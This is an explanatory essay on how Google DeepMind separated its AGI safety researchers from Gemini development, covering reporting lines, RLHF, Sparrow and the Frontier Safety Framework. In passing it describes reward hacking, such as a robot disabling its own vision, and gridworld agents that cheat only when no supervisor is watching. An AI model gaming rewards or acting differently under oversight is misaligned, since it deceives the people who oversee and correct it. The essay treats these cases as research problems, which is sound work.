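# Google DeepMind's Separation of Safety Research from Flagship Model Development

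## What separation means, and why safety researchers' careers matter

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. It also has a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The team has existed since 2016, first at DeepMind and then at the merged company, and for most of that time it was separate from the people building the main models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's closest rivals in AI, some safety researchers went on to lead model development. DeepMind's separation of the two groups may have kept its own safety researchers from doing the same, and from having much say over Gemini.

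Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400m, according to The Next Web. DeepMind's best-known systems are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google Brain, co-founded by the engineer Jeff Dean, was a separate group inside Google Research. Its researchers helped invent the transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models now use. Google owned these two leading AI laboratories, under different managers, for nine years.

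That ended on 20 April 2023, when Hassabis (2023) told his staff that DeepMind and Brain would become a single unit. Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, and Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report in which Google workers said the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to do so. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, the public announcement of the merger, promised systems that were both more capable and safer, and said that the combined team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". (Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google and of its parent company, Alphabet.)

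The merged company developed Gemini and launched it on 6 December 2023 with a post by Pichai and Hassabis (2023), *Introducing Gemini*. Gemini has been Google's flagship model ever since. A flagship is the general-purpose model a company puts its main effort into and builds its products on. The Gemini family is now in its fourth generation. Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release of one version, Carbon, on 10 November 2026 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google presents Carbon as the model for the hardest and longest projects and Hydrogen as the one for quick everyday tasks, with Neon between them.

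### Training a model like Gemini

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training means changing the weights until the function does something useful, and developers do this in two stages.

Pre-training is the first and longer stage. The developers cut text into small pieces (tokens), show the model a stretch of them and have it assign a probability to every possible next token. The error is usually measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If *p* was 0.1 the error is about 2.3, and if *p* was 0.5 it is about 0.7. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a very large amount of data. For Gemini 3 Pro the data included web documents, code, images, audio and video, according to Google's *Gemini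 3 Pro Model Card*. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, and a new generation often starts with a new pre-training run. Google called the run for Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026).

After pre-training, a model can be relied on to do little more than continue text. Given a question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes it answer instead. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, the response is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

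For a maths problem a program can compute the score by checking the answer. For most requests no such check exists, and developers get around this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a number *r* that fits those choices. In the standard version the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

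P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means that people pick A about 73% of the time. The main model then practises against the reward model, which can score far more responses than people could ever read. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since a model that chases the score without limit finds odd responses that the reward model overrates.

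Safety training uses the same methods. If raters are told to prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a weapon, those choices help train the reward model alongside choices about which piece of code is cleaner. Google (2026) describes using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to align its models with its content safety policies, along with safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block some inputs or outputs. Because the techniques overlap, whether someone does safety work has to be judged by the work's aim. Capability work aims mainly to make models able to do more, whatever its side effects on safety.

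### Four kinds of separation

The claim that DeepMind kept safety apart from model building is too vague to check. It could refer to who does the safety work, who manages those people, what they study or who makes the final decision on a release, and it could be true of only one of these.

Separation of staff means that different people do the safety research and the model building. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), led by Rohin Shah, is its main group for technical work on severe and existential risks from AI (existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival). ASAT does its own recruiting. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised posts on ASAT rather than on Gemini. But some safety staff do help build models. Another team, Gemini Safety, does the safety training for current Gemini models, and its daily work is part of post-training.

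Separation in management depends on who each team reports to. A manager controls targets, budgets and promotions, and so has a good deal of power over what a team can insist on. In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). The teams may have kept the same people and projects, but their reporting line certainly changed. All reporting lines in a company eventually meet, so this kind of separation is a matter of degree. According to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind and overseen Gemini's development since August 2026, so the reporting lines of ASAT and the Gemini developers meet at him, if not lower down.

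A team may also have a different research agenda from the developers, as ASAT deliberately did for years. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the team had avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for the risks of future systems. It preferred methods that might still work on AI far more capable than people. By July 2026, part of the team was instead choosing projects it expected to matter for later systems and working with Gemini teams to get them into production.

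Safety staff can also be separated from decisions about changing a model or stopping its release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's policy for testing its strongest models for dangerous capabilities and matching them with safeguards. Suppose a safety researcher runs one of these tests and finds that a new model has reached a level at which it could do severe harm. If the researcher's team can hold the release until the safeguards are ready, safety staff share in the decision. If the team can only send the result to executives, who weigh it against the launch date, safety staff are separate from the decision, even if the researcher sits next to the people who trained the model.

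These kinds of separation can occur independently in practice. In July 2026, ASAT still had its own staff, but its agenda had moved a long way towards Gemini. The work behind the Frontier Safety Framework kept the same subject but came to involve more staff. Shah and Farquhar recall that much of it happened inside ASAT when the first version appeared in 2024, and that it has since spread across a great many teams at Google. A company could also keep its safety researchers in a remote office, on their own projects and under their own director, and still give that director a veto over every release.

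### Drift and safety influence

Careers matter because people carry skill and authority with them when they change jobs. Capability leadership is a post with authority over the pre-training, post-training or overall research direction of a flagship model. Drift is when people hired for safety research move into capability leadership. Jeff Dean held a capability leadership post after the merger, when Pichai put him in charge of the company's most important AI projects, starting with a series of models that handle images and sound as well as text. His appointment was not drift, because Google had not hired him to do safety research.

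Safety influence is the power of safety staff to change how a model is trained, tested, released or restricted. It differs from drift, which concerns what happens to the staff themselves. A single event can involve either, both or neither.

| What happens | Drift? | Safety influence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's developers adopt a safety researcher's training method, and the researcher stays on the safety team | No | Yes |
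| A safety researcher takes charge of pre-training | Yes | Not in itself |
| A safety researcher joins a post-training team, with no authority over its direction | No, though the person may now do capability work | Not in itself |
| A test by safety staff delays a release | No | Yes |
| Other laboratories take up a safety team's paper, and Gemini's developers ignore it | No | No, as far as Gemini goes |

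Some cases are harder to classify. The head of a team that does safety training has authority over part of post-training, but because that part is aimed at safety, the post counts as capability leadership only if it extends to post-training as a whole. A safety researcher who leaves for a rival and runs pre-training there has also drifted, although the former employer's structure can explain less about a career that continued elsewhere. Safety researchers also sometimes do work that resembles capability work. ASAT helped the research organisation Epoch develop a way to combine many benchmarks into one measure of how capable a model is. Shah and Farquhar say the main purpose was to detect an acceleration in AI progress, which would make it safety work even if developers find the measure useful for comparing their models.

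Influence is harder to establish than drift because job titles are usually public and changes to Gemini's training usually aren't. The people who report such changes are also often the ones who made them. The most concrete example from ASAT is the probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to detect a property such as a harmful request. According to Shah and Farquhar, ASAT's researchers worked on probes and helped build them into Gemini's protections against misuse. This work counts as influence in the full sense if Google would otherwise have gone without the protection or added it later. If a product team would have built much the same thing at about the same time, the safety researchers did useful engineering but changed little.

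### The worry on both sides

If a laboratory puts its safety researchers among the people who train its flagship model, they learn the training code and get practice in writing good examples, designing rewards and noticing when a model has found a way to cheat. These skills are as useful for making a model follow instructions as for making it refuse dangerous ones, so a manager who is short of strong post-training people has good reason to offer the safety researchers bigger jobs. This can happen even if everyone involved still believes in the risks of AI, and commercial pressure makes the offers more likely. Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

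If that happens, safety research loses experienced people and capability work gains them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah said that the safety teams inside companies are "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical level" in making AI safe. Readers may discount this a little because he runs such a team, but the more they accept his view, the more it matters when a safety team loses its leader.

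There is a reasonable case for not objecting when a safety researcher becomes head of pre-training. Someone will run pre-training regardless, and it may as well be someone who has spent years thinking about how models go wrong and has the authority to act on it. The disagreement is mostly about whether the person's priorities would change in the job. A head of pre-training is responsible for whether the model beats its rivals, and someone judged on that every quarter may come to weigh a delay for safety much as any other head of pre-training would. The quality of the other candidates also matters, because an unusually able researcher could speed up capability work by more than their caution slows it down.

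Separation also makes it harder to get safety methods adopted. Shah told Wiblin that the developers must produce one set of weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve one of them, such as safety, has unforeseen effects on others. A safety team that works apart from the developers and hands over a finished method has little idea what the method will break, and the developers have good reason to reject it because they will have to fix the problems. To get a change accepted, the safety team needs people who understand the whole process and whom the developers trust, but these are also the people a capability team would most like to hire.

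The worry about distance came up inside Google in September 2026, when the company moved its AI Responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into the organisation that handles global affairs. The team of about 90 people, which is distinct from ASAT, tests models for weapons-related risks and studies their effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported concern among staff that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. Distance from the developers could explain why the team would spot fewer risks, but the loss of independence would come from joining the organisation that does the company's lobbying. Moving a safety team away from model development does not make it independent if it then reports to another part of the business with its own interests.

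Some safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic ended up in capability leadership. Did the separation at DeepMind keep its safety researchers out of such roles? And how much influence over Gemini, if any, did the safety team give up because of the separation?

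## Safety research at DeepMind and Google Brain before 2023

DeepMind set up its AGI safety team in 2016, when it was best known for systems that played games. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, co-wrote some of the team's early papers, and in 2025 the company still named him as the executive sponsor of its AGI safety work. He was probably the team's main link to top management throughout. A 2017 paper that covered much of the team's first agenda had eight authors, including Legg, which suggests that the team was small at first.

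"AI Safety Gridworlds," a 2017 DeepMind paper, described simple games played on a grid. In each game the agent earned a reward it could see, while the researchers kept a second score that it couldn't. In one game a box stands between the agent and its goal, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. Only the hidden score deducts points for this. In another, the agent loses reward for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present. When the two scores differ, as in both these games, the designers have failed to specify what they want. The problem is one of robustness when the scores agree but the agent still does badly because its surroundings have changed or an adversary is interfering. The researchers tested two standard learning agents, and neither did well. Research like this needed little computing power and no access to the company's largest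 systems.

In September 2018, safety researcher Victoria (Vika) Krakovna announced a public blog for DeepMind's safety research (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). In the blog's first post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini kept specification and robustness and added assurance, meaning the ability to monitor and control a system once it is running.

Some people at DeepMind doubted that safety should be a separate specialism. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team there, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that making AI reliable is part of building it, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing it. His argument works well for failures that appear in ordinary use, since any competent developer wants to fix those. But the AGI safety team was worried about systems that nobody had built yet, and a project team with a deadline has little reason to spend time on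 them.

By May 2022 the group, then called Technical AGI Safety, had two subteams recruiting in London. The Alignment Team studied how an AI system might come to knowingly act against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects, including work on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on how hard alignment is likely to be. Researchers chose their own projects, provided they could explain how each would reduce existential risk and persuade a manager and enough collaborators. The team judged ideas partly by abstract argument about whether they could work on much stronger systems, which was quick but, the team admitted, gave up some useful feedback from reality.

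The Scalable Alignment Team, led by Geoffrey Irving, took on fewer projects and tried to make the most promising methods work on the strongest models available. According to DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, much of the team's work was fine-tuning large language models with methods including reinforcement learning from human preferences. The team also worked closely with the people who did DeepMind's large-scale pre-training. The two subteams belonged to the same group but differed considerably in how closely their work was tied to model building.

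### The attempt to become independent of Google

Parmy Olson of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more autonomy from Google for the whole company and had failed. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes her account. Among other ideas, the founders had proposed a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over.

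Google objected largely because of money, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). Google had been covering DeepMind's losses, which reached £477m in 2019, and told the founders that nonprofit status made no sense after so large an investment. A DeepMind spokesperson played down the dispute, telling The Verge that the company had explored various structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

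The founders also wanted outside oversight. When Google bought DeepMind, it promised to set up an ethics board, but the board's membership and powers were never clear. *The Economist* reported in 2019 that the board would own any AGI DeepMind created. After the talks ended, Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Olson identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council.

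The founders wanted to change who decided what to do with the finished system, not to separate safety researchers from model builders. Had they succeeded, both groups would still have worked for the same company under the same chief executive. A board that didn't answer to Google could have refused a launch that Google wanted, whereas a council of Google executives would have had to refuse their own employer. DeepMind would also have been much harder to merge with Brain if it had been a separate legal entity with a nonprofit's duties.

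### Google Brain's arrangement

Researchers at Brain had considerable freedom to choose their subjects. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. It became one of the best-known papers in AI safety, mainly because it turned a speculative worry into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on.

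"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot may knock over a vase because going around it would take longer (a harmful side effect), or earn a reward for seeing no mess by disabling its own vision (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every decision about which objects are rubbish, so it has to learn from limited supervision. It needs to experiment with mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. What it learned in an office may also be dangerous in a factory. DeepMind's "AI Safety Gridworlds" covered several of the same problems in simple grid games a year later.

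Brain does not seem to have set up a standing AGI safety team after the paper. Amodei moved to OpenAI in 2016, and Olah followed in 2018. Other Brain researchers worked on related subjects, such as interpretability and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), but as interested individuals or small groups.

Google Research's Ethical AI team studied the harms of existing systems. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the team and reported to Samy Bengio, a senior Brain scientist. In December 2020 Gebru left after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later and put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge of a wider responsible-AI group. The Ethical AI team worked in the same organisation as the people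 building language models, but this gave it little influence when its findings were unwelcome.

Google's own large language models followed soon afterwards. In 2021 Google unveiled LaMDA, a model for conversation. Its developers shared the safety work with Google's responsible-AI staff, and both groups co-wrote the 2022 paper on the model. They drew up safety objectives from Google's published AI principles and paid raters to label whether conversations met them. They then trained LaMDA to predict the labels, so that it could discard its own unsafe candidate replies and rank the rest by quality. PaLM, which followed in April 2022, was a much larger general-purpose model straight from pre-training. Its team tested it for bias and toxic language and published the results, but the original PaLM had no safety training comparable to LaMDA's.

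At Google Brain, people who worked closely on a model dealt with the immediate harms it might cause, and nobody had the specific job of addressing dangers from much more capable systems. Brain therefore separated safety staff from model developers less than DeepMind did.

### Learning from human preferences

The early safety researchers developed their most consequential method in a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) with Tom Brown and with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg of DeepMind. They wanted to train an agent to do something that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula.

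The agent starts by acting more or less randomly. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. A reward model learns to score every moment of a clip, and the total scores of the two clips predict the person's choice by the same formula that developers now use for pairs of chatbot responses. The agent trains on the reward model's scores, and the person compares some clips of its new behaviour. To save the person's time, the researchers trained several reward models and asked mostly about clips on which the models' predictions differed.

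The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. They also tried the method on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In several games the agent learned less than it did from the real score, but in the driving game Enduro it did better, because people gave it credit for getting close to other cars before it had overtaken any.

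The backflip was a safety result because the robot had learned what a person wanted without anyone specifying it. It was also a new ability. OpenAI later built the method into its products, and DeepMind based a chatbot on it.

### Sparrow

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues presented Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sparrow answered questions in conversation and could search Google for evidence. The researchers started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, and wrote a prompt that showed it how a helpful agent talks.

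DeepMind researchers wrote 23 rules for the chatbot Sparrow. Separate rules forbade it from making threatening statements, giving financial advice and claiming to have feelings. The researchers kept each rule short enough for a rater to apply without reading the others, and asked an in-house lawyer about the ones on legal, medical and financial advice.

Paid raters then did two jobs. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible next messages. If a message came with a search result, they also judged whether the message was plausible and whether the result supported it. In the second, they received a single rule, tried to make the model break it, and reported whether they had succeeded.

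Raters judging the same conversations agreed more about whether any specific rule had been broken (0.53) than about whether the model had said something "harmful" (0.37), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A classifier that took the rules one at a time scored 0.85 at spotting conversations with a violation, compared with 0.77 for a general classifier, where 0.5 would be guessing. The rule-by-rule classifier did better than the general one even with half as much training data.

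Glaese and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the raters' choices. The first gave each message a preference score. The second estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. It took the conversation and the rule's text as input, so a single model could handle every rule.

The researchers first trained Sparrow itself with supervised fine-tuning on messages that raters had preferred and that broke no rule. They then used reinforcement learning, in which Sparrow received the beginning of a conversation and wrote the next message. Some beginnings came from a set of questions or from conversations with people. Others came from a language model prompted to ask hostile questions, or from Sparrow's earlier conversations with itself. The reward for a message was its preference score plus the average of its rule scores, both rescaled so that neither dominated.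 The researchers added small automatic rewards for valid and concise messages, and the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They then collected new ratings on the improved model and repeated the process.

The best version also chose between drafts when it was in use. For each answer it wrote four drafts without searching and four with search results, and kept the one with the highest value of

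score = e^R / (e^R + e^A) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here *R* is the draft's preference score, *A* is the average preference score, and each *p* is the estimated probability that the draft follows one of the *n* rules. Suppose there are two rules. A draft of average appeal that is 90% likely to follow each rule scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A draft one point above average in preference has a first factor of 0.73, but if it is 90% likely to follow the first rule and only 30% likely to follow the second, it scores about 0.38, so Sparrow sends the first draft.

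Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind reported that they succeeded roughly three times as often with the original prompted model. When Sparrow offered evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. The researchers checked 100 ordinary conversations and judged around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, though they noted that someone trying to get false answers from it could do so without difficulty.

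The improvement was uneven, and training made no real difference to how often Sparrow broke the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to spare the raters distress, and they suspected that convincing search results also encouraged some of the violations. Bias could worsen across many answers even when each answer kept to the rules. On one test, the average score for favouring stereotypes rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning (zero would mean no bias), apparently because Sparrow had become less willing to say that it didn't know.

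When the researchers trained a version on people's preferences alone, raters liked its answers much more, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule scores and the hostile conversations to the training reduced violations, and raters still preferred the result to the original model. Whoever trains the model has to choose this balance, so a safety team that joins after training can only ask the developers to change it.

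Sparrow never became a product. Glaese and colleagues built it to test a method, and they warned that the rules would need "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". Hassabis told *Time* in January 2023 that DeepMind was considering a private test release later in the year, and the magazine attributed the delay to work on features such as citing sources. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public that March, and after the merger the company put its effort into Gemini, which probably ended any plans to release Sparrow.

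### How separate the safety staff were

The list of contributions to Sparrow closely resembles that of a post-training team. Amelia Glaese and Nat McAleese were its technical leads, and they designed the model, its reward models and its reinforcement learning with colleagues who also built the training infrastructure and ran the human data collection. McAleese and Irving supervised the project with Lisa Anne Hendricks. The paper lists no affiliation beyond DeepMind for its 34 authors, so it is unclear exactly how many were safety staff, and ethics researchers had a large part in choosing the rules. But the method is almost exactly what the Scalable Alignment Team advertised as its job, and the head of that team helped run the project. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were research advisers, so the safety researchers also had senior management's attention.

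Glaese and colleagues built a chatbot partly for safety reasons. They wanted to gain experience and build tools for supervising very capable AI through dialogue. Irving and others hoped that people would one day do this by discussing the AI's work with it, or by watching two systems argue over whether an answer was good. But by the end of 2022, any company making a chatbot wanted the same kind of experience.

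Some of them had also been involved at an earlier stage. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021) described Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights that beat the best previous results on most of the 152 tasks it was tested on. Irving is the paper's last author, a position that in machine learning usually goes to a senior supervisor. The Scalable Alignment Team later listed Gopher as an example of its work with other teams. The paper discussed uses of language models for safety, but pre-training a model that size and reporting its capabilities is capability work by any ordinary standard.

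Before the merger, DeepMind's Alignment Team was staffed separately from model development. It had its own agenda and dealt with the rest of the company largely by explaining its ideas, once in a two-hour workshop that drew more than 100 people. Irving's Scalable Alignment team was only weakly separate and was already training large models.

DeepMind had no flagship model for anyone to take charge of, so this did not amount to drift. Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow were research projects in a company that also put great effort into games and proteins. A safety researcher who led one of them gained skills but not control of a product. For the same reason, safety staff could shape every stage of Sparrow's training without affecting what the public used. Google's Bard ran on a version of LaMDA at launch.

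## Reporting lines after the 2023 merger

Google changed who managed its safety staff several times between 2023 and 2026. Most of the changes moved AGI safety researchers closer to Gemini. The changes were less consistent for staff who dealt with the harms of existing products. Google moved some of them closer to the developers in 2024 and others further away in 2026.

### The merger

The merger of April 2023 put DeepMind's AGI safety researchers in the same unit as Brain, where many of the people who built Google's language models worked. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that Zoubin Ghahramani, who came from Brain, would report to Kavukcuoglu, and that Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board to oversee research across the unit. Hassabis was to decide the board's membership with Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani, Dean and Legg. Legg, the AGI safety team's sponsor,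 therefore had a say in who oversaw the unit's research. Hassabis didn't mention the safety team itself, and its place in the organization probably didn't change.

Before the 2023 merger, Google's responsible-AI staff and Brain were both part of Google Research, and some of the responsible-AI staff had helped with LaMDA's safety training. Brain left Google Research in the merger, while responsible AI stayed. According to Pichai and Hassabis, Google Research would now report to James Manyika, who already ran Google's Technology & Society teams. As a result, many of the developers whose models the responsible-AI staff examined now worked in a different organisation under a different executive.

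Even after the merger, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did not have sole authority over the flagship model. He was to lead the development of Google's general AI systems, but Dean, whose first big project was the series of models that became Gemini, reported directly to Google's chief executive, Pichai, rather than to Hassabis.

### One head for ASAT and Gemini Safety

In February 2024, less than three months after the first Gemini launch, Google DeepMind announced an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. Its head was Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had also worked for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. She kept her Berkeley lab and split her time between the two jobs.

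The organisation combined existing safety teams with new recruits. Some of its staff had to build safeguards into Gemini, and their early priorities included preventing bad medical advice and protecting children. With the right prompt, users could still get Gemini to write disinformation about the coming American election. A new team in the United States would work on AGI safety alongside the Scalable Alignment researchers in London.

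Dragan argued that present-day harms and catastrophic risks belonged together because the technical remedies often overlap. This is plausible for training methods, but work on present-day harms is tied to Gemini launch dates, while research on systems that nobody has built can nearly always be postponed. A manager responsible for both will be tempted to move researchers off the long-term work whenever a launch is in trouble.

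By August 2024 the AGI researchers had become ASAT. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes the team as having two parts, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment worked on subjects such as interpretability and the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Frontier Safety worked on the Frontier Safety Framework and ran tests for dangerous capabilities. Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with Legg as executive sponsor.

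Dragan's organisation also contained Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment, which studied how to align models with people whose values and viewpoints differ. ASAT and the people doing Gemini's safety training therefore shared a boss, and the boundary between them was loose. Several ASAT projects and most Gemini Safety projects aimed at safety practices that the researchers could test immediately. Gemini Safety did a lot of automated red teaming, using software to search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

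The new organisation reduced the separation in management, but ASAT kept its own staff and most of its own research agenda. Dragan's authority was also limited. Shah and colleagues pointed out that Google runs many products on its strongest models, whereas a smaller laboratory may have one chatbot and one service for outside programmers. For the Frontier Safety Framework to work, ASAT needed the cooperation of product teams that didn't answer to Dragan or even to Hassabis.

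### How large ASAT was

In August 2024 ASAT put its own size at somewhere between 30 and 50 people, depending on who counted as a member. That excluded staff working on present-day safety or on resistance to adversarial attacks. Shah and colleagues also wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point. Dividing by both growth factors gives its size at the start of 2023:

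30 / (1.39 × 1.37) ≈ 16

50 / (1.39 × 1.37) ≈ 26

The team probably had between 16 and 26 people just before the merger, and between 22 and 36 at the end of 2023. These estimates are rough because the team calculated its percentage growth using one fairly arbitrary definition of membership. They assume that a narrower or wider definition would have given the same percentages, which the team expected to be similar.

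Growth of 37% in about eight months meant only 8 to 14 more people. But ASAT's percentage growth in those eight months nearly matched that of the whole previous year, so putting it under the same head as Gemini Safety did not leave it short of staff, at least at first. Its small size in early 2023 also suggests a practical reason for separation. A team of about 20 would have had trouble both placing people throughout Gemini's development and keeping its own research programme.

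### Responsible AI moves to Google DeepMind

In April 2024, Google reversed part of the merger's effect on its responsible-AI staff by moving the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind. Google said it wanted them closer to where models were built. In the same announcement, it said it would also move all the remaining model-building teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, so had the Responsible AI teams stayed, they would have been in an organisation that no longer built the company's main models.

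Google was placing some of its responsibility staff alongside the developers. It had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, a central department that served the whole company, where it was spending more on testing AI. Pichai told employees that the changes would make responsibility clearer at every level and improve the flow of information between models, products and users.

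In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app also joined Google DeepMind (The Decoder, *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind*). Hassabis now oversaw the people who trained Gemini, those who turned it into a chatbot and those who studied its long-term risks. A safety researcher who wanted to change the chatbot no longer had to go to another division, although the app team still had its own managers and targets.

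### A possible grouping with post-training

If ASAT reported to the head of post-training, safety researchers would have the same manager as the people who shape Gemini's behaviour. That manager would be a capabilities leader and could offer them jobs in either safety or capabilities. A job advertisement from early 2026 hints at a similar arrangement.

Google DeepMind advertised for a *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, with an application deadline of 6 March 2026. The person hired would join Post-Training & Alignment, a team of technical programme managers, who plan and coordinate other people's technical work, and would lead the managers working on AI safety. The duties included delivering the data for Gemini's safety training on time, for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and managing a portfolio of research in AGI safety and alignment.

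One person would therefore coordinate work ranging from the next model's training data to ASAT's long-term research. The job involved frequent contact with other Gemini groups, including those responsible for releases and model behaviour, and with safety staff in Mountain View, New York, London and Zurich. By 2026 the company was organising at least some of its AGI safety research and Gemini safety work together.

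The advertisement only establishes shared coordination, though it is reasonable to guess that ASAT's researchers also reported to the head of post-training. Programme managers often have their own reporting line, and a company may group them differently from the researchers they support. The role also required getting agreement "without relying on direct authority", so the programme manager would not have been the researchers' boss. The word "alignment" in the team's name is also ambiguous, because developers use it for making a model follow ordinary instructions as well as for preventing catastrophe.

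### Hassabis hands over to Kavukcuoglu

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still ran Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, noted that Kavukcuoglu did not receive the title of chief executive. Dean announced the same day that he was leaving to start a company, though a Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

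At the time, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and one of Gemini's leaders, Noam Shazeer, had gone to OpenAI. Pichai told staff the company had to speed up. According to Pichai and Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu's new job covered Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and outside developers. Hassabis would advise him on models and research while spending more time on the wider future of AGI.

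*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three anonymous DeepMind engineers who thought the lab was losing independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" and said many colleagues were upset at losing some of their separation from Alphabet. Google disputed this account, and a spokesperson said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

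Three engineers are a small sample of the laboratory, but their account of a gradual change fits the other evidence. One of them said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Hassabis himself wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Axios described Kavukcuoglu as more involved than Hassabis in recent model releases. Kavukcuoglu had probably been running much of Gemini's development well before he got the new title.

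The change still mattered to safety staff because it affected whom they could appeal to in a dispute. Before August, if ASAT and the Gemini developers disagreed and Kavukcuoglu sided with the developers, the safety team's leaders could in principle appeal to Hassabis. He also wanted Gemini to succeed, but he was less directly responsible for its schedule and had spent years trying to get outside oversight of DeepMind's work. After August, the next person up was Pichai, who runs the whole of Google. Hassabis could still give advice, but Kavukcuoglu was free to ignore it. It is hard to know how much ASAT lost, since that depends on whether its leaders would have used the appeal, and disputes of this kind seldom become public.

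Kavukcuoglu came from DeepMind's research side, not Google's commercial side. He joined DeepMind in 2012, before Google bought it, and started its deep-learning team. He had also been a research adviser on Sparrow. His responsibilities may matter more than his background, since he was now both in charge of ASAT and the executive who would have to explain to Pichai why another Gemini model was late.

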